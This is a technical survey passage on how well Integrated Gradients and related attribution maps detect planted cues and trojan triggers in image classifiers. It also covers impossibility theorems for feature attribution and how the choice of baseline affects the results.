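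Zhou and colleagues tested GradientSHAP, a close relative of IG that averages over many baselines taken from other images, but not IG itself. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. The planted cues were a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with noise, and a watermark. They made maps for the 70 networks that reached a test accuracy above 95%. For each map, they calculated the share of the total absolute attribution that fell in the region of the cue, which should be close to 100% if the map finds the cue.

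GradientSHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region had about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside. The method worked better for some cues than for others, and often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. The networks must have relied more on the cue as they became more accurate during training, but the share of GradientSHAP's attribution inside the region rose consistently only for watermarks.

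The remaining 31% may not be an error. The pixels around a darkened centre don't predict a random label by themselves, but a network can use them to detect whether the centre is darker than it should be. The same effect occurred in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, where the model used uninformative features to subtract noise. The 100% target is therefore doubtful for changes in brightness, colour or sharpness. It is less doubtful for a watermark, which the network can usually recognise without using the rest of the image.

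### The planted trigger and the blank map

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label. They inserted a small picture, such as a smiley or a clownfish, into one in every 3,000 ImageNet training images and changed the label to a fixed class. The trigger measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and they blurred its edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect a sharp border. After this training, a ResNet-50 classified 95.8% of images with the smiley as "bullfrog". The four triggers of this kind succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases, which confirms that the network relied on them.

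Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods, including IG, on 100 images with triggers, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They compared each map with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and included an edge detector for comparison.

In an early version of this comparison, the score was the average absolute difference between the map and the mask (the L1 distance). Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except Occlusion almost always lost to a blank map, which is 0 everywhere. Occlusion is a simple method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the network's score changes.

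A blank map is hard to beat by this measure because the trigger is small. It covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the image, so a blank map is wrong on only 8.2% of the pixels and has a distance of 0.082. Now take a map with attributions of 0.5 all over the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else. Its distance is

$$0.082 \cdot (1 - 0.5) + 0.918 \cdot 0.05 \approx 0.087 ,$$

which is worse than the blank map's, although the trigger is ten times as bright as its surroundings and anybody would see it. At these sizes, the trigger has to be more than 11.25 times as bright as the rest to beat a blank map, since there are 11.25 pixels outside it for every pixel inside.

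Casper conceded that losing to a blank map doesn't make a map uninformative, since a person can notice a trigger without seeing all of it highlighted. He added that the blank map is still easy to beat, since a map that marks one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would do so. Both points are correct. The measure penalizes faint attributions spread over a large area, which are common in IG maps of photographs.

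The published paper uses the Pearson correlation between the map and the mask instead. The map in the example scores a perfect 1, because it has one value on the trigger and a single lower value everywhere else. The blank map has no correlation, since it doesn't vary. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. IG did not beat it on average, but five other methods did by a modest margin: the plain gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that replace features and measure the effect.

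This is evidence against IG, but the new measure also has a weakness. A map's correlation with the mask can be 0 even when the map marks the trigger exactly. This would happen if half the trigger's pixels had an attribution of 1, half had −1, and all other pixels had 0. The grid experiments suggest that such mixed signs are common in IG maps. A fairer test of whether IG finds the trigger would also score the absolute values and the sums over patches. Occlusion has an advantage here because it covers a compact object with a compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

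### Cues that interact

A network may also use one object to decide whether another matters. In the five complex SMERF tasks, the output depends on more than one object. IG's average share of attribution on the relevant objects barely reached 0.5. No method's average reached 0.5 on another measure, the overlap between the relevant objects and the pixels with the highest attributions. In the IG maps that Kim and colleagues show for all seven rules, almost every object lights up in every image, so a user could not tell which rule the network follows.

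One of the rules shows where the difficulty comes from. If the large box is present, the output is 1 when the small box is there too and 0 when it is not. If the large box is missing, the output is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. Let $b$, $s$ and $t$ stand for the large box, the small box and the letter B, each 1 if present and 0 if not. The simplest function that follows the rule is

$$F(b, s, t) = bs + (1 - b)\,t .$$

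Its derivatives are $s - t$ for the large box, $b$ for the small box and $1 - b$ for the letter. Averaging them along the line from an empty image gives the following attributions.

| Objects in the image | Output | Relevant objects in SMERF | IG, large box | IG, small box | IG, letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small box and B | 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large box and B | 0 | Large box | −½ | 0 | ½ |
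| Both boxes and B | 1 | Both boxes | 0 | ½ | ½ |

In the top row, all the attribution is on the relevant object. In the other two, half of its magnitude falls on the letter, which SMERF counts as irrelevant. A trained network may not change as smoothly between the combinations as $F$ does, but the experiment had a similar outcome. For this rule, most methods succeeded on images with the letter and only the small box, and all clearly failed on images with the large box, with or without the small one. The large box with the letter B was the worst combination for 13 of 15 methods.

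Whether IG is wrong here depends on what reliance means. Kim and colleagues are right that the letter makes no difference to the output for this image, since swapping it changes nothing while the large box is present. But the letter would decide the output if the large box were gone, and the line IG integrates along passes through images in which the large box is faint.

The large box in the bottom row gets zero attribution for the same reason. Removing the box from the image leaves the output at 1, because the network then relies on the letter.

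### False alarms and cues that nobody suspects

So far, the question has been whether a map marks a cue that the network uses. Someone who inspects a network for faults also needs the map to leave the cue unmarked if the network ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their measure of reliance is a probability,

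$$P\big(\text{the network predicts class } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{it did not predict } j \text{ without the cue}\big),$$

where $j$ is the class that the cue goes with. They call a network spurious if this probability is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it is below 0.1 for all cues and classes.

They made maps with IG, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, and compared them by structural similarity in three ways:

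- For a known cue, they compared the spurious network's map of an image that contains the cue with a mask of the cue. High similarity is good.
- For false alarms, they compared the normal and the spurious network's maps of an image that contains the cue. High similarity is bad, because the map then looks the same whether or not the network relies on the cue.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the two networks' maps of an image without the cue. High similarity means that nothing in the map would make a user suspicious.

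The methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. They were also prone to false alarms, and none reliably revealed a cue the tester did not know about.

IG's sensitivity axiom guarantees zero attribution only for a region that has no influence on the output, so false alarms are consistent with IG's perfect record on disconnected photographs. In a normal network, a tag may still slightly affect the output without changing the prediction. Because IG multiplies by the image, a bright tag can then stand out in the map, especially if the display stretches the attributions to fill the full range of brightness.

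The result for unknown cues counts less against the methods' faithfulness than against the plan to find hidden cues by looking at clean images. If an X-ray has no tag, a map of it cannot mark the tag, so even a perfectly faithful map for the spurious network could look the same as one for the normal network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to compute attributions for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation and argues that some of them may reveal unknown cues.

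Failures also come from how people use the maps. In an earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog images with a network's predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Maps | Normal network | Network relying on the background |
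|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| IG | 3 | 3 |

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the typical participant preferred the normal network. With IG maps, the median answer was the same for both networks, although IG matched the background mask best when a computer compared the maps. The study was small, and equal medians can hide differences between individual answers, but this is direct evidence that a map can contain the right information without conveying it to its users. One reason may be that IG multiplies by the image, which leaves the dog visible even when the background matters more.

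A larger study in the 2022 paper had 200 participants and used SmoothGrad to represent attribution methods. The SmoothGrad maps did not help people detect the networks that relied on spurious cues, even when the researchers had told them which cues to expect. Only a method that tests the influence of a concept the user names in advance helped, and only for visible cues. The study did not include IG, so its results are better evidence about attribution maps in general than about IG.

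### From planted cues to ordinary networks

Planted cues differ from most of what a network learns because they are local, easy to outline and almost perfectly tied to one class. Casper and colleagues also trained the network to give a wrong answer whenever an ordinary photograph contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. These natural triggers worked in only 31% to 43% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for the inserted pictures. The test of attribution methods used only the inserted pictures. Success on these strong cues therefore doesn't show that a method would find a weaker cue that the network uses occasionally, alongside many others.

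Kim and colleagues regard scores on their artificial images as a rough upper limit on what a method can achieve in practice. Scores dropped when the images had stadium backgrounds, which supports this view, though the objects were the same simple ones. If so, a failure on an easy task is more informative than a success, provided that the scoring is fair. The evidence that IG fails is strongest where objects interact and where people have to act on the maps. It is weaker for the planted trigger, because that result depends heavily on how the measure treats faint attributions and mixed signs.

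The kind of network may also matter. The IG results on SMERF, the spurious cues, the triggers and the grids date from 2020 to 2023 and come from convolutional networks. IG may not find cues equally well in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the removal tests of Guo and colleagues, IG ranked lower on a transformer than on a ResNet50.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the method on a network trained to use a known cue before interpreting a real network. A hospital that worries about tags on its X-rays could assign the X-rays random labels, add tags to some of them to match the labels, and train a network of the same type as the real one. If IG fails to mark the tag in this test network, an unmarked tag in the real network is no reassurance. If IG does mark it, the hospital still needs a second test network that ignores the tag, to check whether IG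 marks the tag there too. The hospital can also run the real network on X-rays with and without the tag to measure the tag's effect directly.

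## What can be inferred in principle from Integrated Gradients scores

The hospital has to run its network on X-rays with and without the tag because an IG map might not tell it what the tag does. Some of the obstacles are practical, such as noisy scores or displays that mislead the eye. But even an exact score can point the wrong way. Take a model with one feature,

$$f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x,$$

at the input $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. The derivative is $1.6x - 1$. Its average on the way from 0 to 1 is −0.2, and the distance is 1, so the attribution is −0.2. A user might conclude that the feature pushes the output down and that more of it would lower the output further. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +0.6. If the feature goes up from 1 to 1.1, the output rises from −0.2 to −0.132.

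The output falls from 0 to about −0.31 at $x = 0.625$, then rises to −0.2. IG's score does not reflect this turn because, with a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. The following models have the same outputs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and therefore the same score.

| Model | IG attribution at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.2x$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.22 |
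| $-\min(x, 0.2)$ | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $0.8x^2 - x$ | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.132 |

Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether a small increase in the input will lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged. Another complete method with the same baseline would not help, because it would also have to give −0.2.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this problem extends to models with many features and to every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

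They treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ of an input moves by at most $\delta$, and has two candidate answers. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same, and the alternative that it changes by some set amount. The user applies a rule $h$ that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule may be as simple as "reject if the pixel's score is above 0.01" or arbitrarily complicated, but it can use only the attributions.

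Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the sets of models that fit the two hypotheses, and $A(f)$ the attributions for model $f$. Both measures take the worst case over their set:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(A(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(A(f)).$$

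A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and any other rate of guessing also gives a sum of 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method and every rule,

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1 .$$

No rule based on such attributions is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing.

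The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that its baseline value lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. With a black baseline, this assumption holds when the user asks about making a mid-grey pixel 10% brighter or darker. It fails when the user asks about a black pixel, but IG gives that pixel a score of zero for any model, so its score is uninformative anyway.

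The second assumption is that the models the user considers possible include some that behave in each of the two candidate ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition, since a large enough one can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Linear models do not meet it, and for them IG's attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the user can recover the weight $w_i$ by dividing by the known difference $x_i - x'_i$.

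Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some figure would improve the result. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to the pixels of a watermark, but it may respond to them even if their attribution is zero.

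Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real example of this inference. In an analysis of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose a criterion lowers the measure by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 when a second criterion also applies. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, zero, yet dropping it while the second remains lowers the measure by 1.

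### How the proof works

The proof builds pairs of models that behave differently near the input and get the same score. For an example with one feature, let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and $\delta = 0.2$. The user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Consider

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.25x & x < 0.8 \\ x & x \ge 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.25x & x < 0.8 \\ 2 - x & x \ge 0.8 \end{cases}$$

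Between 0.8 and 1.2, the output of $f_0$ rises with a slope of 1 and the output of $f_1$ falls at the same rate. Both models output 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so by completeness both attributions are zero. The user sees the same prediction and score for both models, so must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$. The specificity is at most $1 - p$ and the sensitivity is at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

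The general construction keeps whatever behaviour the user is asking about near the input and continues it as a straight line outside that region. We can choose the slope of this line to set the output at the baseline, and therefore the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since the model can ignore the added features. The same construction can give any two scores to two models that behave identically near the input, by giving them different outputs at the baseline.

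Any method of summarising complicated models will give some pair of different models the same summary. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this, but their result is stronger because the two models differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about.

### Worst cases and average cases

A rule could be right about every network ever trained and still fail by this standard, because one contrived model in each set is enough to make the rule do badly on both measures. The proof uses such models. With images, they respond to one pixel and ignore the rest, so they could not recognise a dog. A user who knows that the network is accurate can rule them out.

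Accuracy helps less than we might expect, however. Take an accurate network and a photograph in which a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now add to the network's score for "dog" the term

$$h(t) = 0.1\,t\,(t - 0.5),$$

where $t$ is the brightness of that pixel. The term is zero for a black pixel and zero at 0.5, so the IG map of this photograph stays exactly the same. On other images, the score changes by at most 0.05, which affects the label only in close cases. But the slope at our pixel has changed by 0.05. Two accurate networks can thus share a map and respond differently to a small change in a pixel, although the need for accuracy limits how large the hidden difference can be. Whether training produces networks with such ripples is a question for experiments.

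Bilodeau and colleagues also give a theoretical answer to the worst-case objection. They consider the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, which include the example at the start of this section, and draw $a$ at random from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. But the proof requires a distribution of baselines with mean zero and rules out the use of a single baseline, so the result does not apply to IG in its usual form.

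For $n = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the attribution is $a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so IG is wrong in about 15% of draws. A user who ignored the attributions and always answered "falling" would be wrong about twice as often, in the 31% of draws where the slope is positive. Under the proof's own conditions, the error is between 29% and 31%, so the attributions barely improve on that guess. The average error of a complete method can therefore depend heavily on the baseline, even among simple parabolas.

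### Small changes, groups of pixels and the baseline

People rarely read a saliency map one pixel at a time. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which we can still recognise if any one pixel is missing, but less easily if a whole wheel is missing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for groups of features, so adding up the scores over the wheel does not restore a guarantee. However, their counterexamples are again sums of functions that each depend on a single pixel. A network that recognises wheels has to combine pixels, and the proof does not show how often the scores would mislead a user about such a network.

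A more basic defence of IG is that it measures a different quantity. In the example with one feature, −0.2 is exactly how much the output changes when the feature goes from 0 to 1. The theorem does not contradict this, because its first assumption excludes questions whose range of changes includes the baseline. It therefore does not apply to a removal test that replaces pixels with black when the baseline is also black. IG can still be wrong on such questions, but the cause is then interaction between features, as in the "or" and "and" models.

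*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and warns against confusing an attribution with the causal effect of changing a feature. On this view, a user should choose a baseline that matches the comparison they care about. For example, a doctor who wants to know why a network classified a scan as diseased might use a healthy version of the same scan. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error in the attributions that shrinks as the chosen baseline gets closer to the ideal healthy scan, provided that the network's gradients are limited in size and don't change too fast. The proof defines the attributions for the ideal scan as correct, so it supports using an approximate healthy scan but doesn't show that IG is the right way to answer the doctor's question.

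The defence works only for users who want to compare the input with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues point to research that uses IG to decide which features to adjust so that a model treats groups of people fairly. Those researchers need to know how changing the present input would affect the output, and they can't necessarily learn that from a score that compares the input with zero.

### The experiments

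Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the theorem's worst cases. They used five tabular datasets, including wines and credit applications, and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds. The image networks had average test accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%, respectively. They took 20 test examples from each dataset and sampled ten pixels from each image to save computing time.

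To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of the image for each pixel, changing only that pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. In the recourse task, they checked whether the average output was higher when the pixel's value went up than when it went down. In the spurious-feature task, they checked whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases from other images. The user's rule was to compare the attribution with a threshold in the first task, and the attribution's magnitude with a threshold in the second. They tried 40 thresholds to trace how sensitivity trades off against specificity.

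IG and SHAP performed about as well as guessing on nearly all datasets. IG's results differed between two baselines, zero and the minimum value of each feature, but were often close to guessing with both. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. LIME does this by fitting a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues report on a poster about the work that the tests' plain accuracy was also no better than guessing, although it could exceed 50% because one answer was more common than the other.

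On the image datasets, every method performed close to chance, including the plain gradient, so these results are not evidence of a problem specific to IG. They also can't show that completeness caused the failure, because the plain gradient failed too and does not satisfy completeness.

The gradient's failure is surprising, since it measures the response to very small changes exactly. One explanation is that the slope of an image network changes a lot within 10% of a pixel's range. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conjecture that gradients did better on tabular data because those networks were simpler. Single pixels may also have had too little effect to measure well. When they tried changes of less than 1% of a feature's range, the output did not change within the computer's numerical precision.

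The sampling of pixels probably worsened IG's results on MNIST, since most of each image is black background, where IG's score is always zero with a black baseline. The experiment also did not test sums of scores over regions, which were much more reliable than single-pixel scores in Rao and colleagues' grids. The experiment is good evidence that users should not read a pixel's score as the effect of slightly changing that pixel, but much weaker evidence about whole objects.

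### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then measuring the answer by running the model. They prove that this works for spurious features if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to detect an effect of at least 0.01 when a pixel moves by up to 0.05. Because the output can't jump, such an effect means that it differs from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. If we move the pixel by a random amount within the range in each of eleven trials, the probability that they all miss this stretch is at most $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%. If the pixel has no effect, the output won't change in any trial, so there can be no false alarm.

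Limiting how fast a model's output can change does not ensure that different models get different IG attributions. Neither $f_0$ nor $f_1$ has a slope steeper than 1, yet their IG attributions are the same.

The number of model runs needed for direct testing grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten watermark pixels and effects of this size, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. Nobody could search all possible changes to a hospital tag made of several hundred pixels. But the hospital only wants to know the effect of removing the tag, which takes two runs per X-ray to measure.

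IG takes less computation when a user has no particular change in mind. It scores all 150,528 input values of an Inception image with a few hundred gradient calculations at most, whereas testing each value separately would take at least 150,528 runs. The theorem implies that the highest scores are not guaranteed to belong to the pixels worth testing. Researchers use the removal tests and planted cues to check whether they usually do.

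### Later theory

The theorem shows how little we can conclude from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG's do. Some later papers misdescribe it. *The Attribution Impossibility* presents it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient succeeds where IG fails, with perfect specificity and sensitivity if the changes to the input are small enough. Their proof sets the size limit on those changes separately for each model. A user who has to fix the limit in advance has no such guarantee, because a model can be flat at the input and steep right next to it.

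Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a more general result of this kind. They ask whether an explanation tells us anything substantial about a model beyond its prediction. Suppose we know that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, and we know its output for one input. An explanation rules out all functions in the class that would have received a different one. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining functions are less able to fit random labels. They measure this ability by the Rademacher complexity,

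$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right],$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly accurate but uninformative, since it rules out nothing new.

For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, gradients are uninformative. We can take the function that best fits the random labels and change it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input, so that it has the required gradient there and keeps its values at the random inputs. SHAP uses much larger parts of the input space, but it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative for simpler classes. Gradients are informative for functions whose gradients are limited in size and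 rate of change, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees, given enough random inputs.

Günther and colleagues leave open whether their argument covers IG, because IG collects gradients along a whole line. But the argument extends to IG with a single baseline, as long as there are at least two features. The line has no thickness, so inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution will miss it. We can take the function that fits the random labels best, replace it with the explained model inside a very thin tube around the line, and blend the two smoothly at the tube's edge. The new function has the same IG scores as the explained model and still fits the labels as well as before. The scores are therefore uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions.

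That class is far larger than the set of networks that training is likely to produce. In practice, then, what we can infer from a map depends on what else we know about the network. Günther and colleagues, who work with tabular data, propose that developers supply some of this knowledge. A developer could guarantee that the model is smooth, or that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. The second guarantee makes gradients informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. There may be a parallel in image classification, where they note that networks that resist small perturbations often have interpretable gradients.

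### Scores as local weights

Srinivas and Fleuret had already found that completeness conflicts with another natural requirement for a map, which they call weak dependence on the input. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. They argue that a map should depend only on the region's linear function, as the plain gradient does, so two images in the same region should get the same map.

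"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that no saliency map can in general satisfy two properties at once. The first is completeness, which means that we can recover the model's output from the map and the image. The second is that wherever the model is linear, the map depends only on that linear function and not on the particular image. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, but a map has only $D$ numbers. A map with the second property therefore has too few numbers to describe every such function, and we can't always recover the output from it, even with the image.

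Their example for IG uses a function with two linear regions. The following ReLU network agrees with it in both:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

When both inputs are below 1, this equals $x_1 + 3x_2$. When both are above 1, it equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. The table gives the IG attributions for three inputs in the upper region, with a baseline of (0, 0).

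| Input | IG attribution of $x_1$ | IG attribution of $x_2$ | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

IG ranks $x_2$ first at one input, $x_1$ first at another, and the two equally at an input in between, although the network responds to small changes in the same way at all three. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. But at the first input, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 2.5, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 3.5. The IG scores equal these effects exactly because the two features don't interact here. A ranking by the effect of removing features and a ranking by sensitivity to small changes can both be correct, but a user who expects one and receives the other will be misled.

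Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by explaining the output with more numbers. The output of a ReLU network equals the sum of each input times its gradient, plus the sum of each bias (a constant that a unit adds to its inputs) times its gradient. Their method, full-gradients, reports both kinds of term and satisfies both properties, but it sometimes reveals little about the input. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant at the front and nothing to $x$. To make an ordinary map, Srinivas and Fleuret add up both kinds of term at each position in the image, and they describe the result as an approximation.

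Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, reply that completeness and weak dependence are compatible if the baseline lies in the same linear region as the input. In the network above, the input (4, 4) with the baseline (3, 3) gets attributions of 3 and 1, which match the weights. The match depends on both features being equally far from the baseline. With a baseline of (3.9, 3), still in the same region, the attributions are 0.3 and 1, and $x_2$ again looks more important. To recover the weights, the user has to divide each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. Keeping the baseline in the same region also loses IG's original advantage over the gradient, because every attribution is zero if the region is flat due to saturation.

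### Is completeness worth having?

Both impossibility results involve completeness, so one response is to drop it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It starts with indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region of inputs and 0 outside it, because we can be confident about the right explanation for such simple models. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range of inputs, and the full model's attributions are the corresponding sums of the indicator functions' attributions.

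Defenders of completeness can answer that an attribution is supposed to be a share of a total. If a method could freely double all its scores, a score of 0.2 would mean nothing by itself. Dividing every score by the sum of their absolute values is another way to fix the scale, but the results would no longer be in units of the output. Completeness also rules out the gradient's failure under saturation.

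A separate argument favors IG over other complete methods. Suppose we describe images with new coordinates, one measuring progress along the line from the baseline to the image and the others measuring deviations from that line. Only the first coordinate differs between the baseline and the image, and IG gives it the entire change in output. A method that uses a curved path can give credit to coordinates that have the same value at both ends. This argument matters for attributions between a network's inner layers, which often have no natural axes. It has less force for saliency maps, because pixels already come with their own axes, and it will not persuade anyone who rejects completeness.

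Critics can reply that most users don't need a total. Someone who wants to know whether a watermark matters needs the effect of changing it, whether or not the effects of all regions add up to the score. The total also has a drawback. To make the sum come out right, IG has to give the network's response to a nearly black image the same weight as its response to the photograph itself, even if the user only wants to know about the photograph.

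## How the baseline and the path cause errors, and whether modified versions avoid them

Nearly black images affect an IG map because the user picked a black baseline and IG follows a straight line from it to the photograph. Either the baseline or the path can put attribution in the wrong place. Most proposals for improving IG change the baseline, the path, or the weight of each point on the path.

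### Evidence in the colour of the baseline

Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline scores zero, whatever the network. This didn't matter in the ten-pixel example, where the black pixels were only background, but a network can also use dark pixels as evidence.

Suppose a network detects a bright pixel next to a dark one by computing $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$. For the image (1, 0), it outputs 1. With a black baseline, IG gives 1 to the bright pixel and 0 to the dark one, although the output would fall to 0 if the dark pixel turned white. Changing only the baseline to white reverses the attributions, giving 0 to the bright pixel and 1 to the dark one.

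In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) made IG maps of photographs for Inception V4, a later relative of the classifier in the camera example. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the map leaves out pixels of that colour instead. They point out that a baseline is meant to represent missing features, which a method should not credit, but black in a photograph doesn't mean missing. They compare this to a medical model with blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but it gets no attribution if the baseline is also 0.

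One of their experiments shows how IG could miss a planted cue. They altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the class, from 0 for the digit 0 up to 255 for the digit 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch confirmed that it relied heavily on the patch. For the digit 0, the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline must give it zero attribution, even if the network uses the black corner to identify a 0.

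### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compare four baselines that are not a single colour:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its own. No pixel can match it, but it contains a lot of information about the image, so it no longer stands for absence.
- A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way that people find natural. Pixels in smooth areas hardly differ from their blurred values, so the map favours edges and texture.
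- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value. Some pixels will match their random value by chance and score close to zero.
- Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the image itself, with the same drawback.

Averaging the maps from many baselines reduces the accidents of any one random draw. If the baselines come from a distribution $D$, such as the training images, the result is called expected gradients:

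$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Expected gradients can give a black pixel a nonzero score, because most training images are not black at that position. But the blind spot can remain. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the score is $w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, so a pixel that matches the average of the baselines scores zero. This exact cancellation is unlikely in a deep network, because the gradients differ from one baseline to the next. Expected gradients also need more samples than IG before the scores add up to the right total.

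To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the removed pixels were replaced with blurred values, so a baseline may do well in such tests because it matches the replacement values. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, and they did not name a best baseline.

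In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) tested several baselines by localisation. They measured the probability that a random pixel inside the region that people marked scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so chance is 0.5.

| Baseline for IG | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
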